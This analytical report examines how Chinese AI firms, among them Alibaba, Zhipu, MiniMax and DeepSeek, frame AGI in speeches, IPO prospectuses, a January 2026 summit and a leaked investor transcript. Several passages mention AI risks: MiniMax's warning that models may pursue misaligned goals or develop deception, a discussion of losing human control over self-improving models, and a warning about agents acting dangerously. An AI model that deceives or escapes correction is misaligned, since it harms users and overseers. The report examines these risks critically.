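浙江日报's *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用”* (2026) reports that Alibaba is already using recursive self-improvement to train the next generation of Qwen. In the experiment, the model built its own training process and data, which is part of the self-learning that Wu predicted in 2025. The experiment didn't use raw data from factories and vehicles, which he had named as the other condition.

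### How Wu dealt with danger

In his 2025 speech, Wu asked how people would coexist with an intelligence greater than their own. "We are optimistic about the future," he answered, then described programmers who give an instruction at night and have a finished system by morning. He expected each person eventually to have the equivalent of 100 graphics chips working for them. He didn't mention loss of control, misuse, money or staff for safety, or any reason to slow down or withhold a model.

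Wu raised the question of danger himself in a prepared speech, then answered it by talking about productivity. This omission is more significant than Liang Wenfeng's silence in his early interviews, because nobody had asked Liang about danger.

He also leaves human control out of his description of the third stage, where it would matter most. In the second stage, AI works towards goals that people have set. He doesn't say who sets the goals in the third, and he expects models to correct their own biases as they learn. He did mention privacy, but as a weakness of the way companies use models today. His answer to the industry's growth was "saturation investment" to help bring about the era of ASI.

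Press accounts of the 2026 speech don't include any remarks about danger or restraint either, though reporters may have left out a short passage. The closest remark, in 李's paraphrase, is that AI should align with human culture, aesthetics and values. Wu was explaining why models need to understand sounds, images and facial expressions, so he seems to have meant that AI should be easier to deal with, rather than that it should be kept under control. The only thing he said was holding Alibaba back was the shortage of equipment.

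Alibaba sells some tools for controlling agents. At the conference it introduced AgentCore, which lets companies restrict what their agents can access and record what they do, and a separate product that runs agents in isolated environments. These could prevent an agent from deleting a customer's files. But they are not a policy for Alibaba's own self-improvement experiments, and Alibaba's announcement included no result that would have made the company stop the run.

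### Conviction and cloud marketing

Alibaba's shares rose after the 2025 conference. ChinaTalk published two explanations for Wu's speech there. In one, guest columnist Afra argues that Wu sincerely believes in superintelligence. Wu is one of Alibaba's founders, rarely speaks in public and has a reputation for being technical and reserved. Large Chinese technology companies had also avoided grand visions since 2020, when the authorities cancelled the share sale of Alibaba's affiliate Ant after Jack Ma criticised regulators. Afra writes that no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before Wu's speech.

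ChinaTalk's editor also thought Wu seemed sincere, but thought money was a better explanation. Investors were rewarding companies that promised large AI investments, and Alibaba's shares rose on its cloud growth and renewed commitment to spending. Alibaba therefore had good reason to present itself as believing in superintelligence.

Wu could easily be sincere and also know that the speech would help sales. The spending that followed shows that he expects much more demand for AI, but not that he expects superintelligence, since an executive who believed only in useful agents would build many of the same data centres.

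How Alibaba treats its researchers is a better test of whether it wants ASI more than cloud revenue, because a company that did would presumably protect the team building its models. In March 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Qwen's technical work, announced he was leaving. The head of post-training also left, and the head of Qwen's coding models had gone to Meta in January, according to *人事动荡余波未定，阿里云新战略能兑现吗？* (2026). About six months after Wu promised saturation investment, Zhou Jingren, then the cloud business's chief technology officer, told staff that the team was short of resources.

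That same month, Wu took personal charge of a new group, Alibaba Token Hub. It combines the model researchers with the teams that sell Qwen to companies and consumers, and Alibaba describes its purpose as creating, delivering and applying tokens. The researchers gain direct access to the chief executive, but they also become part of a business that he will judge by customer usage.

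## The two stock-market listings and the AGI-Next summit of January 2026

Zhipu and MiniMax rely on outside investors, unlike Alibaba. Zhipu's shares started trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax's on 9 January. On 10 January, Tang Jie of Zhipu, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Lin Junyang of Alibaba and Yao Shunyu of Tencent spoke at AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing.

Investors can sue a company over a misleading prospectus, but a gloomy remark at a summit carries little legal risk. Zhipu allows the most direct comparison between what a company says in a prospectus and at the summit, because MiniMax had nobody on the summit's panel.

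### How the prospectuses present AGI

Both companies posted near-final drafts of their prospectuses on the exchange's website in late 2025, with the share prices blacked out. Zhipu mentions AGI in the second sentence of its overview, tracing its origins to "the bold idea of pursuing innovation toward artificial general intelligence". It doesn't define the term in the summary chapter. It comes closest when it lists three human faculties it says machines need to think like people: deep thinking, cognition and the use of tools.

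Zhipu then sorts its products under the three faculties, with reasoning models under deep thinking, image and video models under cognition, and agents under tool use. The list does not include self-learning and consciousness, which Zhang Peng put on his scale of AGI levels. Investors therefore saw a version of the goal that Zhipu's existing products already partly met.

MiniMax says in its overview that it is driving AI "towards performing the full range of human intellectual tasks", including planning and applying knowledge across different fields. That is a reasonable description of AGI, but the overview doesn't use the term. In a profile reproduced by the financial news site Caproasia, however, MiniMax calls itself a leading global "Artificial General Intelligence technology company". Its lawyers may have preferred an equally ambitious description in the overview to a label with no agreed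 meaning.

Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Zhipu on its share sale, calls AGI the company's "ultimate goal". But the market forecasts in the prospectuses don't depend on reaching it. Zhipu cites an estimate that Chinese spending on large language models will grow from 5.3 billion yuan in 2024 to 101.1 billion in 2030. If Zhipu kept its 6.6% share of the market, its sales in 2030 would be about 6.7 billion yuan. At its early-2025 gross margin of 50%, that would leave 3.3 billion yuan after the direct costs of serving customers. Zhipu was already spending on research at a rate of 3.2 billion yuan a year, not counting marketing and administration. So even this growth would not make Zhipu profitable unless it also won a larger share, improved its margin or held down its research costs.

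### Research spending, losses and the money raised

Both companies listed under a Hong Kong rule for technology companies that can't meet the exchange's usual financial tests. Their research cost several times what their customers paid them. (The table converts Zhipu's figures at 7.25 yuan to the dollar.)

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | $43 million | $30.5 million |
| Research and development, 2024 | $303 million | $189 million |
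| Net loss, 2024 | $408 million | $465 million |
| Research spending per dollar of revenue, 2024 | $7.03 | $6.19 |
| The same, latest period in 2025 | $8.35 (six months) | $3.37 (nine months) |
| Share of proceeds planned for research | 70% | About 90% |

The net losses slightly overstate how fast the companies were using up cash. Zhipu lost 2,358 million yuan in the first half of 2025, but 429 million of that was an accounting charge on financial instruments held by its earlier investors. By its own measure, Zhipu used an average of 327 million yuan in cash a month. It had 8.9 billion yuan in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of October, enough for about 27 months at that rate.

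Zhipu sold 37.42 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, which valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion), according to Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). That was about 150 times its 2024 revenue. At its top offer price, MiniMax would be worth HK$50.4 billion, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax Kicks Off $540 Million Hong Kong IPO Amid AI Gold Rush* (2026), or more than 200 times its 2024 revenue. Investors still applied for more than 1,159 times as many Zhipu shares as the company offered to the Hong Kong public, and the price rose 13% on the first day, China Daily (2026) reported.

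Zhipu planned to put HK$2.92 billion into research on general-purpose models, enough for about ten months at its early-2025 rate of research spending. It would split the rest equally among its platform for selling access to models, partnerships and investments, and general costs. *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* (Liao, 2025) reports that MiniMax expected to raise about HK$3.8 billion after expenses. The research portion would last about 22 months at MiniMax's 2025 rate, and its *Global Offering* assigns the remaining HK$381.8 million to general purposes. Neither company could therefore reach AGI on this money unless AGI was very close, but the listings gave them time and made it easier to sell more shares later.

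The companies' revenue came from products and services only loosely connected with AGI. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax earned 35% of its revenue from its character-chat app Talkie and its Chinese version, and 33% from its video generator, Hailuo. Its general-purpose agent, the product closest to the aim in the overview, brought in 1.4%. Zhipu earned 85% of its revenue in early 2025 by installing models on customers' computers.

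### The disclosed risks

Zhipu picks out twelve major risks in its summary. They can be sorted into four groups and set beside the fuller chapter on risk in MiniMax's draft:

| Kind of risk | Zhipu's twelve major risks | MiniMax's risk chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Eight, including competition, rapid technical change and doubts about achieving AGI | Continuing losses, competition, loss of users, removal from app stores |
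| Legal | Two: regulation and weak protection for its inventions | Copyright claims, rules on online content, privacy |
| Supply | Two: reliance on others for compute, and loss of key staff | Outside cloud services, export controls, loss of key staff |
| AI harm | None | Fraud, false information, cyberattacks, self-harm, misaligned goals |

The comparison favors MiniMax, since a full chapter has room for risks that a summary leaves out. Still, Zhipu's summary shows which risks the company thought investors should read first. The only AGI risk it mentions is "substantial uncertainties in the future realization of AGI", meaning that shareholders might lose money if AGI doesn't arrive. It doesn't mention the possibility that AGI arrives and does harm.

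MiniMax's most concrete legal risk is a lawsuit that Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Discovery and other film studios filed in September 2025. They allege that Hailuo produces videos and images of their characters. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully copies. The studios listed about 500 works, so MiniMax put the worst case at $75 million, or 1.4 times its revenue for the first nine months of the year.

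MiniMax goes much further on AI harm than Zhipu does in its summary. It warns that its products could contribute to self-harm or suicide, or make minors emotionally dependent on them. It has an obvious reason to mention these risks, because its largest source of revenue is a companion app, Talkie. In December 2024, Apple removed an earlier version of Talkie from its store in some countries for about two months, without giving a reason. MiniMax changed some of the app's features during that time, partly to improve "risk management".

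MiniMax then writes that AI models may "pursue goals misaligned with user or societal interests", that advanced systems might develop unexpected abilities such as strategic planning or deception, and that competitive pressure could make the dangers worse. By loss of control, people mean both that an AI system acts against human intentions and that people might be unable to correct it. MiniMax discusses only the first. The consequences it describes are damage to its own reputation, attention from regulators and a loss of users' trust.

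Lawyers probably wrote the passage, but it is the most explicit account of misaligned AI in any of these companies' January statements. MiniMax doesn't go on to name a test for deception or a result that would make it withhold a model.

The company's warning about open source is more revealing, because its lawyers evidently thought about open release in some detail, but as a threat to sales. MiniMax tells investors that competitors could build on the models it publishes and that someone might dispute the terms of an open-source licence. It doesn't mention that outsiders could remove a model's safeguards, or that MiniMax couldn't recall the weights.

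Neither company reports safety spending separately from its other research spending. Zhipu's plan for the proceeds has no heading for safety, and although readers can work out what the company pays for warranties (6.7 million yuan in six months), they cannot work out what it pays to make its models safe. MiniMax mentions the cost of safety once, when it says that lawsuits over self-harm could force it to spend more on "safety, compliance and customer support".

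### Zhipu's formula for the value of AGI

Listed companies must keep reporting, and MiniMax published its first annual accounts as a listed company in MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Zhipu offered investors something more unusual in March 2026. Writing under its registered name, Knowledge Atlas, it announced a formula it had derived internally:

AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale

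Zhipu says that the upper bound of intelligence determines pricing power, and that the number of tokens determines how much value the technology produces. The formula is therefore close to price times quantity, which gives the revenue of any business. It doesn't help investors judge whether Zhipu is approaching AGI, because nobody has a unit for the upper bound of intelligence.

The formula also leaves out costs. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu took in 29.1 million yuan from customers who used its models over the cloud and spent 29.2 million serving them. Selling a thousand times as many tokens at the same prices and costs would have produced a larger loss. Zhipu may have raised its prices or cut its costs since then, but the business would score just as high under the formula if it hadn't.

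Investors were willing to fund the company again. In July 2026 Zhipu set out to raise about $4 billion by selling 19.8 million shares at HK$1,588 or more each, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). That minimum price was over 13 times the January price. Zhipu also plans to raise up to 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to the journalist Lee in *Listed less than half a year, Knowledge Atlas seeks A-share return*.

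### Tang Jie on the gap with American models

In its prospectus, Zhipu cites a July 2025 evaluation on twelve tests in which its GLM-4.5 model ranked third in the world and first in China. GLM-4.5 scored 63.2, while competing models scored between 46.3 and 65.0. An investor could easily conclude that Zhipu was less than two points behind the best American model.

Tang gave a different impression at the summit. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that some people might think Chinese models had overtaken American ones, but that the gap "might still be widening". He said Chinese companies felt good about releasing open models, while most American models remained closed. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026) has a milder version, in which he says the gap may not have narrowed. Only the milder version is consistent with an unchanged gap, so it is safest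 to say only that Tang doubted China had caught up.

His point about closed models is sound if he was thinking of open-source rankings, which leave out the best American models. It doesn't account for the results of Zhipu's twelve tests, which also covered closed models. But American laboratories may have had stronger unreleased models, and tests can miss weaknesses that users notice.

As an example of such a weakness, Tang said that after Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users told the company that the model produced many bugs and couldn't program a working version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies*. Zhipu responded by collecting many programming environments in which software could check whether the model's code worked, and using them for reinforcement learning. The prospectus includes the model's coding scores but not this story. The scores and the complaints are both compatible with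 a model that was good at short, well-defined problems.

He also acknowledged that Zhipu had expected chat to replace search, but by the time it launched its chatbot in 2023, about a dozen competing products already existed, and none attracted as many users as expected. After intense internal arguments, Zhipu bet on coding at the start of 2025.

Tang risked little by being candid. He is one of a group of shareholders who jointly controlled about a third of Zhipu before the listing, but its shares had already begun trading. A wide gap is also a good argument for more support. Later in the event, he said the government could help researchers by improving the environment for innovation, and the moderator, Li Guangmi, called for more capital and compute for China's AGI industry. Tang's pessimism served a purpose, as the test scores did, though that doesn't make him wrong.

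### Yang Zhilin and Tang Jie on scaling

Yang Zhilin's talk covered token efficiency and long context, two of the three parts of the plan he presented that March. He said transformers outperform an older design, the LSTM, mainly on long texts. The gap is much smaller on short ones. Long texts matter more for agents than for chatbots, because an agent has to keep track of everything it has already tried.

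A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much of this computation. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the computation grows only tenfold, but the summary usually loses details. Yang said Moonshot's new design, Kimi Linear, was the first of its kind to beat full attention on long tasks, and that it ran six to ten times as fast. He also described QK-Clip, the method that stopped K2's attention scores from growing out of control during training.

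Yang Zhilin said K2 could make two to three hundred tool calls in one task. Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said that errors compound exponentially, which is a reason for caution about such long chains. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete 100 steps correctly about 37% of the time and 300 steps about 5% of the time. An agent that can notice and correct its mistakes can do far better, so the ability to recover may matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

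Yang Zhilin also said that future models would need more "taste". Tokens from different models are not interchangeable, unlike electricity, which is the same whichever power station produces it. This is a good objection to measuring progress by the number of tokens sold, as Zhipu's formula partly does. It is also hard to reconcile with Wu's later description of intelligence as a commodity.

Tang was more doubtful than Yang about making models larger. He accepted that it still worked but called it the dumbest way to raise the limit of intelligence. He said developers had increased their training data from about 10 to 30 terabytes and might reach 100, but they could spend one or two billion on the increase and gain very little. He wanted the field to measure "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of investment.

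He distinguished scaling what is already known, by adding data and compute, from looking for new things to scale. He was confident that a new approach would emerge in 2026, perhaps from continual learning, memory or multimodality, and hoped that Zhipu would find it. He said that a new architecture combined with continual learning might make machines "just a little bit stronger than humans". This was more hopeful than Zhipu's prospectus, published weeks earlier, which warned that AGI might not be achieved, but the two statements are consistent because he said only that it might happen.

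### What would count as self-learning

Yao Shunyu thought self-learning had already begun. He said that Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project, and that Cursor, a coding tool, retrained its model on users' data every few hours. He called this a gradual change rather than a sudden leap.

Yao thought the greatest obstacle to self-learning was imagination. When OpenAI developed reasoning models, people could picture the result in advance, such as a score on mathematics problems rising from 10 to 80. Nobody had described a result as clear for self-learning. Yao asked whether it should be a trading system that makes money or a solution to a scientific problem that people had failed to solve. Zhipu's scales of AGI levels also lack a clear description of what self-learning should achieve.

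Lin Junyang separated self-learning from automated AI research. He thought an automated AI researcher might not need much self-learning, because training models could become a standardised process. He expected understanding users to be harder, and was unimpressed by the memory features of the time. He said a model that remembers past events and keeps using your name doesn't seem very clever.

### Compute and research culture

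Lin had estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. He was more worried about how each side used its compute. American companies put a huge amount into next-generation research, while Alibaba used most of its compute to serve existing customers.

This makes the gap in research larger than the gap in chips. Suppose an American laboratory has 100 units of compute and uses half for research, while a Chinese one has 10 units and needs 8 for its customers. The American laboratory has ten times as much compute in total but 25 times as much for research, 50 units against 2.

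Lin saw some benefit in scarcity, because it forces engineers to design algorithms and infrastructure together, which richer labs have less reason to do. He had missed a chance to do this himself in 2021, when Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether models would still be transformers in three years, the time they needed to produce a chip. Lin said he didn't know whether he would still be at Alibaba by then. Transformers were still standard in 2026, and he regretted not having pushed the designers harder.

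Zhipu had expressed less concern about its own supply of technology in its prospectus. After the American government put it on the Entity List, an export blacklist, in January 2025, Zhipu told investors that the blacklisting had no material effect on its business because it hadn't relied on the restricted goods. It did not claim to have enough compute, and it listed its dependence on outside providers as a major risk. Still, someone who read only the prospectus would underestimate how much a lack of compute constrained the industry.

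Yao said the main hardware bottlenecks were the machines that print advanced chips and the software that runs on those chips. But he thought culture was more important. Chinese researchers prefer "safer" problems, he said, meaning ones somebody has already shown to be solvable. They can reproduce a proven training method within months but hesitate to work on long-term memory, where success is uncertain. He also thought Chinese laboratories paid too much attention to rankings, and praised DeepSeek for caring less about them.

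Liang, whose career had been very different, had also complained about imitation in 2024. But Yao had a more forgiving explanation. He said OpenAI started on these problems in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023, so much of the difference might disappear with time.

### The odds of a Chinese company leading

Li Guangmi asked the panel for "the probability that the world's most advanced AI company will be a Chinese team" in three to five years, and what would have to change. When he repeated the question to Lin, he asked about the "leading" company instead. That could be a different company, since one with a weaker model might lead in sales.

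- **Yao** thought the probability was quite high but gave no number. He cited electric vehicles, where Chinese companies had caught up quickly once others had shown the way.
- **Lin** called it a dangerous question and, when pressed for a number, said 20%. He considered that very optimistic.
- **Yang Qiang** gave no number. He was more hopeful about consumer products than about business software.
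- **Tang** gave no number either. He acknowledged a gap in research and put his hopes in younger people who were willing to take risks.

Lin's figure covers all Chinese companies together, so he must have thought Alibaba's own chance was lower. When asked whether the gap in compute frightened him, he said he could accept not being the best in the world if Qwen's models solved real problems. MiniMax told investors that it was "not in a position to express a view on the likelihood" of any of the risks it described, so a summit is the better place to learn what an insider expects.

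Yao's optimism is hard to reconcile with some of his other answers. He named OpenAI as the company most likely to lead the next major change in method if that change came in 2027. His electric-vehicle example shows that Chinese companies can overtake others in a technology that already works, but he thought the unsolved problem was whether China could originate the next one.

He also explained why having the second-best model might put a company at a disadvantage. He described an engineer with ten tasks a day, of which the best model completes eight or nine and a weaker one five or six. The engineer doesn't know in advance which tasks will fail, so using the weaker model means more checking as well as more work. He argued that businesses will therefore pay much more for the best model. This is a serious problem for Kai-Fu Lee's view that a company can comfortably wait a few months for an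 open model to catch up.

### Who raised safety at the summit

Lin was the only company speaker on the panel to describe a danger from AI's own behaviour. He was discussing models that decide for themselves how to respond to their surroundings, without waiting for a person's instruction. He said this creates a problem of "behavioral safety" that is bigger than content safety. He worried less about a model saying the wrong thing than doing it, and gave the hypothetical example of throwing a bomb into a conference venue. He compared the solution to bringing up a child, who needs good values as well as abilities. His warning appears in Geopolitechs' version but not in ChinaTalk's shortened one.

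Lin described the danger more clearly than either Liang or Wu had in public, and his description applies directly to the agents Alibaba sells. But he immediately added that self-learning with real agency was a critical next step. He didn't suggest delaying it, and he mentioned no staff, budget or test for behavioural safety.

Yang Qiang described the same development but did not warn about it, though systems that choose their own goals would be the hardest for people to control. He expected agents to pass through four stages, depending on whether people or the AI set the goals and made the plans. People do both in the first stage and the models do both in the last, when he said they would be truly intelligent.

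Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor and one of China's most senior AI researchers, spoke about the subject at the greatest length. He divided future AI into systems that act, systems that can bear responsibility, and systems with conscious experience, the kind he said people fear most. He told company leaders that they could concentrate on the first two but had to consider alignment and governance.

Zhang questioned whether machines should align with humans at all, arguing that people are greedy and deceptive and machines originally were not. This is a good objection to copying human behaviour, but a weaker one to alignment in the usual sense of making a system do what people want, because people don't want their own software to deceive them. A model trained on human writing can also learn deception from it, so machines don't necessarily start out honest.

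Zhang said the most important task in AI governance was to govern the researchers and users rather than the machines. He asked entrepreneurs to accept responsibility for this but proposed no rule requiring them to. His speech closed the summit, so none of the company leaders had to respond to it.

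## Liang Wenfeng's investor meeting of May 2026

On 20 May 2026, four months after the AGI-Next summit, Liang Wenfeng spoke to investors online for almost four hours as DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time. A transcript leaked in July, and it contains far more about how he expects to reach AGI than his interviews from 2023 and 2024.

### Where the transcript comes from

The leaked document is a 42-page PDF, which 姚 (2026) examines in *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*. According to a note in the PDF, its compiler ran a recording through speech recognition, had an AI system tidy the result and did not mark who was speaking. The compiler warns that some names and numbers may be wrong. 姚 couldn't find the recording online. Tencent Tech, a news outlet whose parent company had just invested in DeepSeek, published an edited version with 118 of Liang's remarks. Koutian Wu translates and annotates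 them in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*.

EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) still described the text as unconfirmed in October. The best evidence that it is authentic is in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), which reports that an unnamed institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for the meeting and the content.

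A month before the leak, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) quoted a source on an online meeting in May. The source said Liang had told investors that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make models more intelligent, and nothing else. The transcript is therefore probably a real record with mistakes in it. Its resemblance to Liang's old interviews adds little evidence that it is real because, as 姚 points out, a text that matches a familiar public image is both easy to believe and easy to fake.

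Some mistakes in the translations change the meaning, so important passages are worth checking in two versions. The English version published by the Chinese business site 36Kr makes the yuan figures ten times too large. Chinese writers count large sums in units of 亿, or 100 million, so 500亿 yuan is 50 billion, not 500 billion. In Koutian Wu's translation, Liang gives "not open-sourcing" as an example of restraint, but the full Chinese text has "open source" there, which fits the rest of what he says.

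The transcription software also garbled product names. When an investor asks about coding agents, Liang calls the "Office" level a fairly certain goal and the "MIS" level an uncertain one. These are probably Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's models, since another investor later asks about matching "O4.7". The Low Down instead takes "MIS" for a training framework at DeepSeek.

### The roadmap

Liang compares AI's progress to a staircase on which each step makes use of the ones below:

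1. Language models provide the base.
2. Chain of thought, the step taken in 2025, lets a model reason in writing before it answers. Liang thinks this has already taken AI past the best people at competition mathematics and programming.
3. Agents, the step for 2026, can do a wider range of tasks. He expects them to reach a limit as well, while still being unable to replace an employee.
4. Continual learning would remove the obstacle that keeps agents from replacing employees.
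5. AI then develops its own successor.
6. Robots, or "embodied intelligence" (具身智能), do housework and care for the elderly.

Liang says people define AGI differently and that this needn't stop DeepSeek from aiming at it. His closest approach to a definition is his answer to an investor that he wants AGI to develop the next version of the model while AI has no body, and the next robot once it has one. In 2023 he spoke only of "human-like" AI. The new description is easier to test, but it would exclude a system that could do every office job except AI research.

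### From learning on the job to doing everything

Liang uses an example from office work to argue for continual learning. A manager can tell someone who has worked there for two months to get Xiao Wang. An AI would need to know who Xiao Wang is, what Xiao Wang's job is, where to look and what to be careful about. Nobody can write down all the context that an employee picks up. Liang thinks AI could replace everyone if it could spend two months learning the job in the same way.

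His argument has four steps:

1. With complete context and instructions, AI already does better than people.
2. People have the context because they keep learning.
3. AI that kept learning would acquire the context too, and could then do everything people can do.
4. AI research is one of the things people do, so the AI could develop its successor.

The versions differ on the third step. In *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a collection of 52 of Liang's remarks, the model can do "everything" humans can do (所有事情), while 李 and 温 have "almost everything" (几乎所有). "Almost everything" makes better sense, because the AI has no body at this stage and Liang puts housework and elder care later, so he must mean mental work.

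Koutian Wu makes the strongest objection, that continual learning may be necessary for this but isn't sufficient. A model could retain every experiment it had run and still be unable to identify which question was worth asking next, or whether its test measured the right thing. The office example leaves out this difficulty, because an employee who spends two months learning a new company's names, habits and procedures arrives with the judgment to use them.

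An investor gave Liang a chance to answer this objection by asking whether taste and intuition would still matter once AI could improve itself. He replied that AI doesn't lack either, and that its taste is fine when it writes an essay. But a reader can judge an essay in minutes, while a research idea may need months of experiments before anyone knows whether it was good. Elsewhere in the full Chinese text, he lists getting the model to ask its own questions as a separate problem, to be solved after continual learning. If the software transcribed him correctly, he had already conceded part of the objection.

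The order of the steps is also doubtful, because AI may start to develop its successors before it can learn like an employee. Four months after the meeting, Alibaba reported that a Qwen model had worked through 33 cycles of improving its own training, but it did not claim a breakthrough in continual learning. Liang partly allows for this possibility. He says DeepSeek's first aim for each new model is to help DeepSeek's researchers build the next one, which he considers the fastest route to AGI. The models don't yet do this work autonomously, but he says they are already very useful.

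Liang's roadmap depends on continual learning, but it has no date for that step. He says nobody has a method that works, although he is sure one exists, and that solving learning may take many technologies. DeepSeek has no dedicated project for it. Its researchers treat it as a "lucky dip", in The Low Down's translation, in which anyone can try an idea using few chips.

He also puts continual learning first to save work later. In the published versions, he says it would make "general intelligence" (通用智能) easy to achieve, whereas building it by hand now would take a great deal of data and labour. ChinaTalk sums up his thesis as an "inevitable causal relationship" between automated learning and general intelligence.

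But "general intelligence" may be a transcription error for "embodied intelligence" in this passage. The investor had asked whether DeepSeek would "also" build it after solving continual learning, which would be an odd question to ask about the company's main goal. Earlier in the meeting, Liang had described starting with robots as hard and tiring work. If he meant robots here too, the passage doesn't support the claim that AGI follows easily from continual learning.

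### A singularity without a critical point

Liang called the stage at which AI develops its successor a "singularity" (奇点), then immediately said it isn't one. He expects a continuous and perhaps long process, and said people use the word out of habit because early futurists did. When an investor asked whether this meant there was no critical point, he agreed there wasn't one, but said progress would be non-linear because AI can speed up AI research.

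Both can be true. Suppose a new version of a model takes 12 months to develop, and each version makes research 20% faster. The next version takes 10 months, the one after that 8.3 months, and the tenth about 2.3 months. No single version marks a break with the past, but by the tenth, research is more than five times as fast as at the start.

The speed-up could also stall. Koutian Wu notes that if AI proposes ten times as many experiments but the laboratory has no additional chips to run them on, the shortage of chips limits how fast research can go. That limit would affect DeepSeek sooner than its American rivals.

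### Why DeepSeek won't make videos

Liang doesn't pursue anything he thinks won't raise the upper limit of intelligence. He considers video generation a good business but unrelated to that limit. After OpenAI showed its video model, Sora, companies of every size built their own, and he says the small ones later dropped them.

He also leaves world models out of the current stage and treats images and sound as a component that matters mostly for products. He reasons that a model without images and sound will be unable to do some tasks, but researchers can still find out whether a learning method works. DeepSeek does plan to add images and sound to later versions of V4.

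In 2024 Liang had listed multimodality among his three main bets. Other companies still give it much more weight. ByteDance made world models its first priority for 2026, and Jiang Daxin's last stage before AGI is a world model. If a model needs to predict the physical world to reason well, DeepSeek will have started late. Liang would answer that an AI able to do research can build the missing parts itself, but this again depends on continual learning, which is still unsolved.

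### The argument for commercial restraint

Feng (2026) reports that the transcript became popular in China because Liang's talk of restraint appealed to readers who value humility and long-term ambition. Liang argues that AI may eventually account for 10% of the world economy, so even a tiny share of that would be enormous. He therefore prioritizes raising DeepSeek's chance of reaching AGI over increasing its market share. He compares today's consumer and business revenue to sesame seeds and AGI to a watermelon.

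The size of the prize doesn't justify this choice by itself. A company's expected revenue from AGI is roughly its chance of getting there (*p*), times its share of the market (*s*), times the value of the market (*V*):

expected revenue = *p* × *s* × *V*

Suppose *V* is $10 trillion a year, about a tenth of the world economy. A company with a 10% chance and a 2% share can expect $20 billion a year. If restraint doubles its chance to 20% but halves its share to 1%, it can still expect $20 billion. Restraint pays only if it raises the chance by a larger factor than it cuts the share, whether *V* is $10 trillion or $10 billion.

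Liang therefore needs a further premise, and he offers two. One is that a small share of such a large market is enough for DeepSeek, so more money would matter little. An investor might not agree. The other is that chasing market share makes AGI less likely, and he gives several reasons for it:

- **Staff.** He calls a stable team DeepSeek's only core interest. When the company cut the price of one model to a quarter, employees cheered in the group chat.
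- **Time.** DeepSeek makes few products and leaves many of their faults alone. Employees can therefore spend at least half their time on research of their own choosing, and they rarely work overtime.
- **Opposition.** A company that tries to take everything makes enemies. Liang thinks one that wants 5% of the world economy will lose to one content with 1%, which will lose to one content with 0.1%, until the share is too small to live on.

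The point about staff is the most convincing, because rivals can copy DeepSeek's published methods more easily than they can rebuild its team. But Liang goes too far when he says that DeepSeek will certainly build AGI if the team stays together. The same people could stay together for ten years without solving continual learning. The argument about shares assumes that customers will switch to a cheaper model, but Yao Shunyu argued in January that businesses will pay much more for the best one.

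Liang's restraint still allows large profits. DeepSeek sets its prices so that a new batch of hardware pays for itself in ten months. He equates this with a sixfold profit, which is correct only if the hardware lasts five years (60 months divided by 10). Strictly, that figure is revenue of six times the purchase price, before electricity and other costs. Over three years it would be 3.6 times. When an investor said a ten-month payback was too profitable, Liang agreed that DeepSeek could cut prices.

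But he also says that doubling the price would hardly reduce use, so revenue would nearly double.

### Outside money and control

In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was chips, not money. In 2026 he raised money partly to buy chips and partly to give employees stock options, which he says greatly reduced the risk of losing employees. According to a Chinese account translated in Sinocism (2026), the round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang, 10 billion from Tencent and 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital invested 3 billion each, and a national AI investment fund invested 1 billion.

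The investors valued DeepSeek at 367.5 billion yuan before the round. If everyone bought ordinary shares at that price, the other investors' 30 billion yuan bought about 7% of the company. Jiang reports that Liang's own contribution was meant to keep him in charge of DeepSeek's direction. The outside investors therefore have little power to make DeepSeek put products before AGI.

Liang told investors that he expected business revenue of several hundred million dollars in 2026 if demand kept growing, and that $1 billion might cover all of DeepSeek's costs. The $1 billion can't include the chips he wanted, because he hoped to spend 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) on them that year. If the technology stopped improving, he thought DeepSeek could survive as a listed company by selling access to its models.

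*梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026) reports that in July DeepSeek was planning a second funding round at a valuation of about 480 billion yuan and a Shanghai listing in 2027. ChinaTalk says that Liang reportedly paused the round and postponed the listing after the leak. A delay would protect his strategy for longer, since public shareholders are likely to be less patient than investors he chose himself.

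### One-twentieth of the compute

Liang attributes nearly every difference between Chinese and American AI to compute. He told investors that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. Dylan Patel had guessed 50,000.

Liang estimated that China's largest models use tens of billions of parameters for each token, while the largest in the world use about 800 billion. Training a model of that size would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, not counting the experiments beforehand. Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its chips.

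Liang says Chinese companies use one-twentieth of America's compute to do what American companies did earlier. This roughly fits his figures for model size, because using 800 billion parameters to process a token takes 16 times as much computation as using 50 billion.

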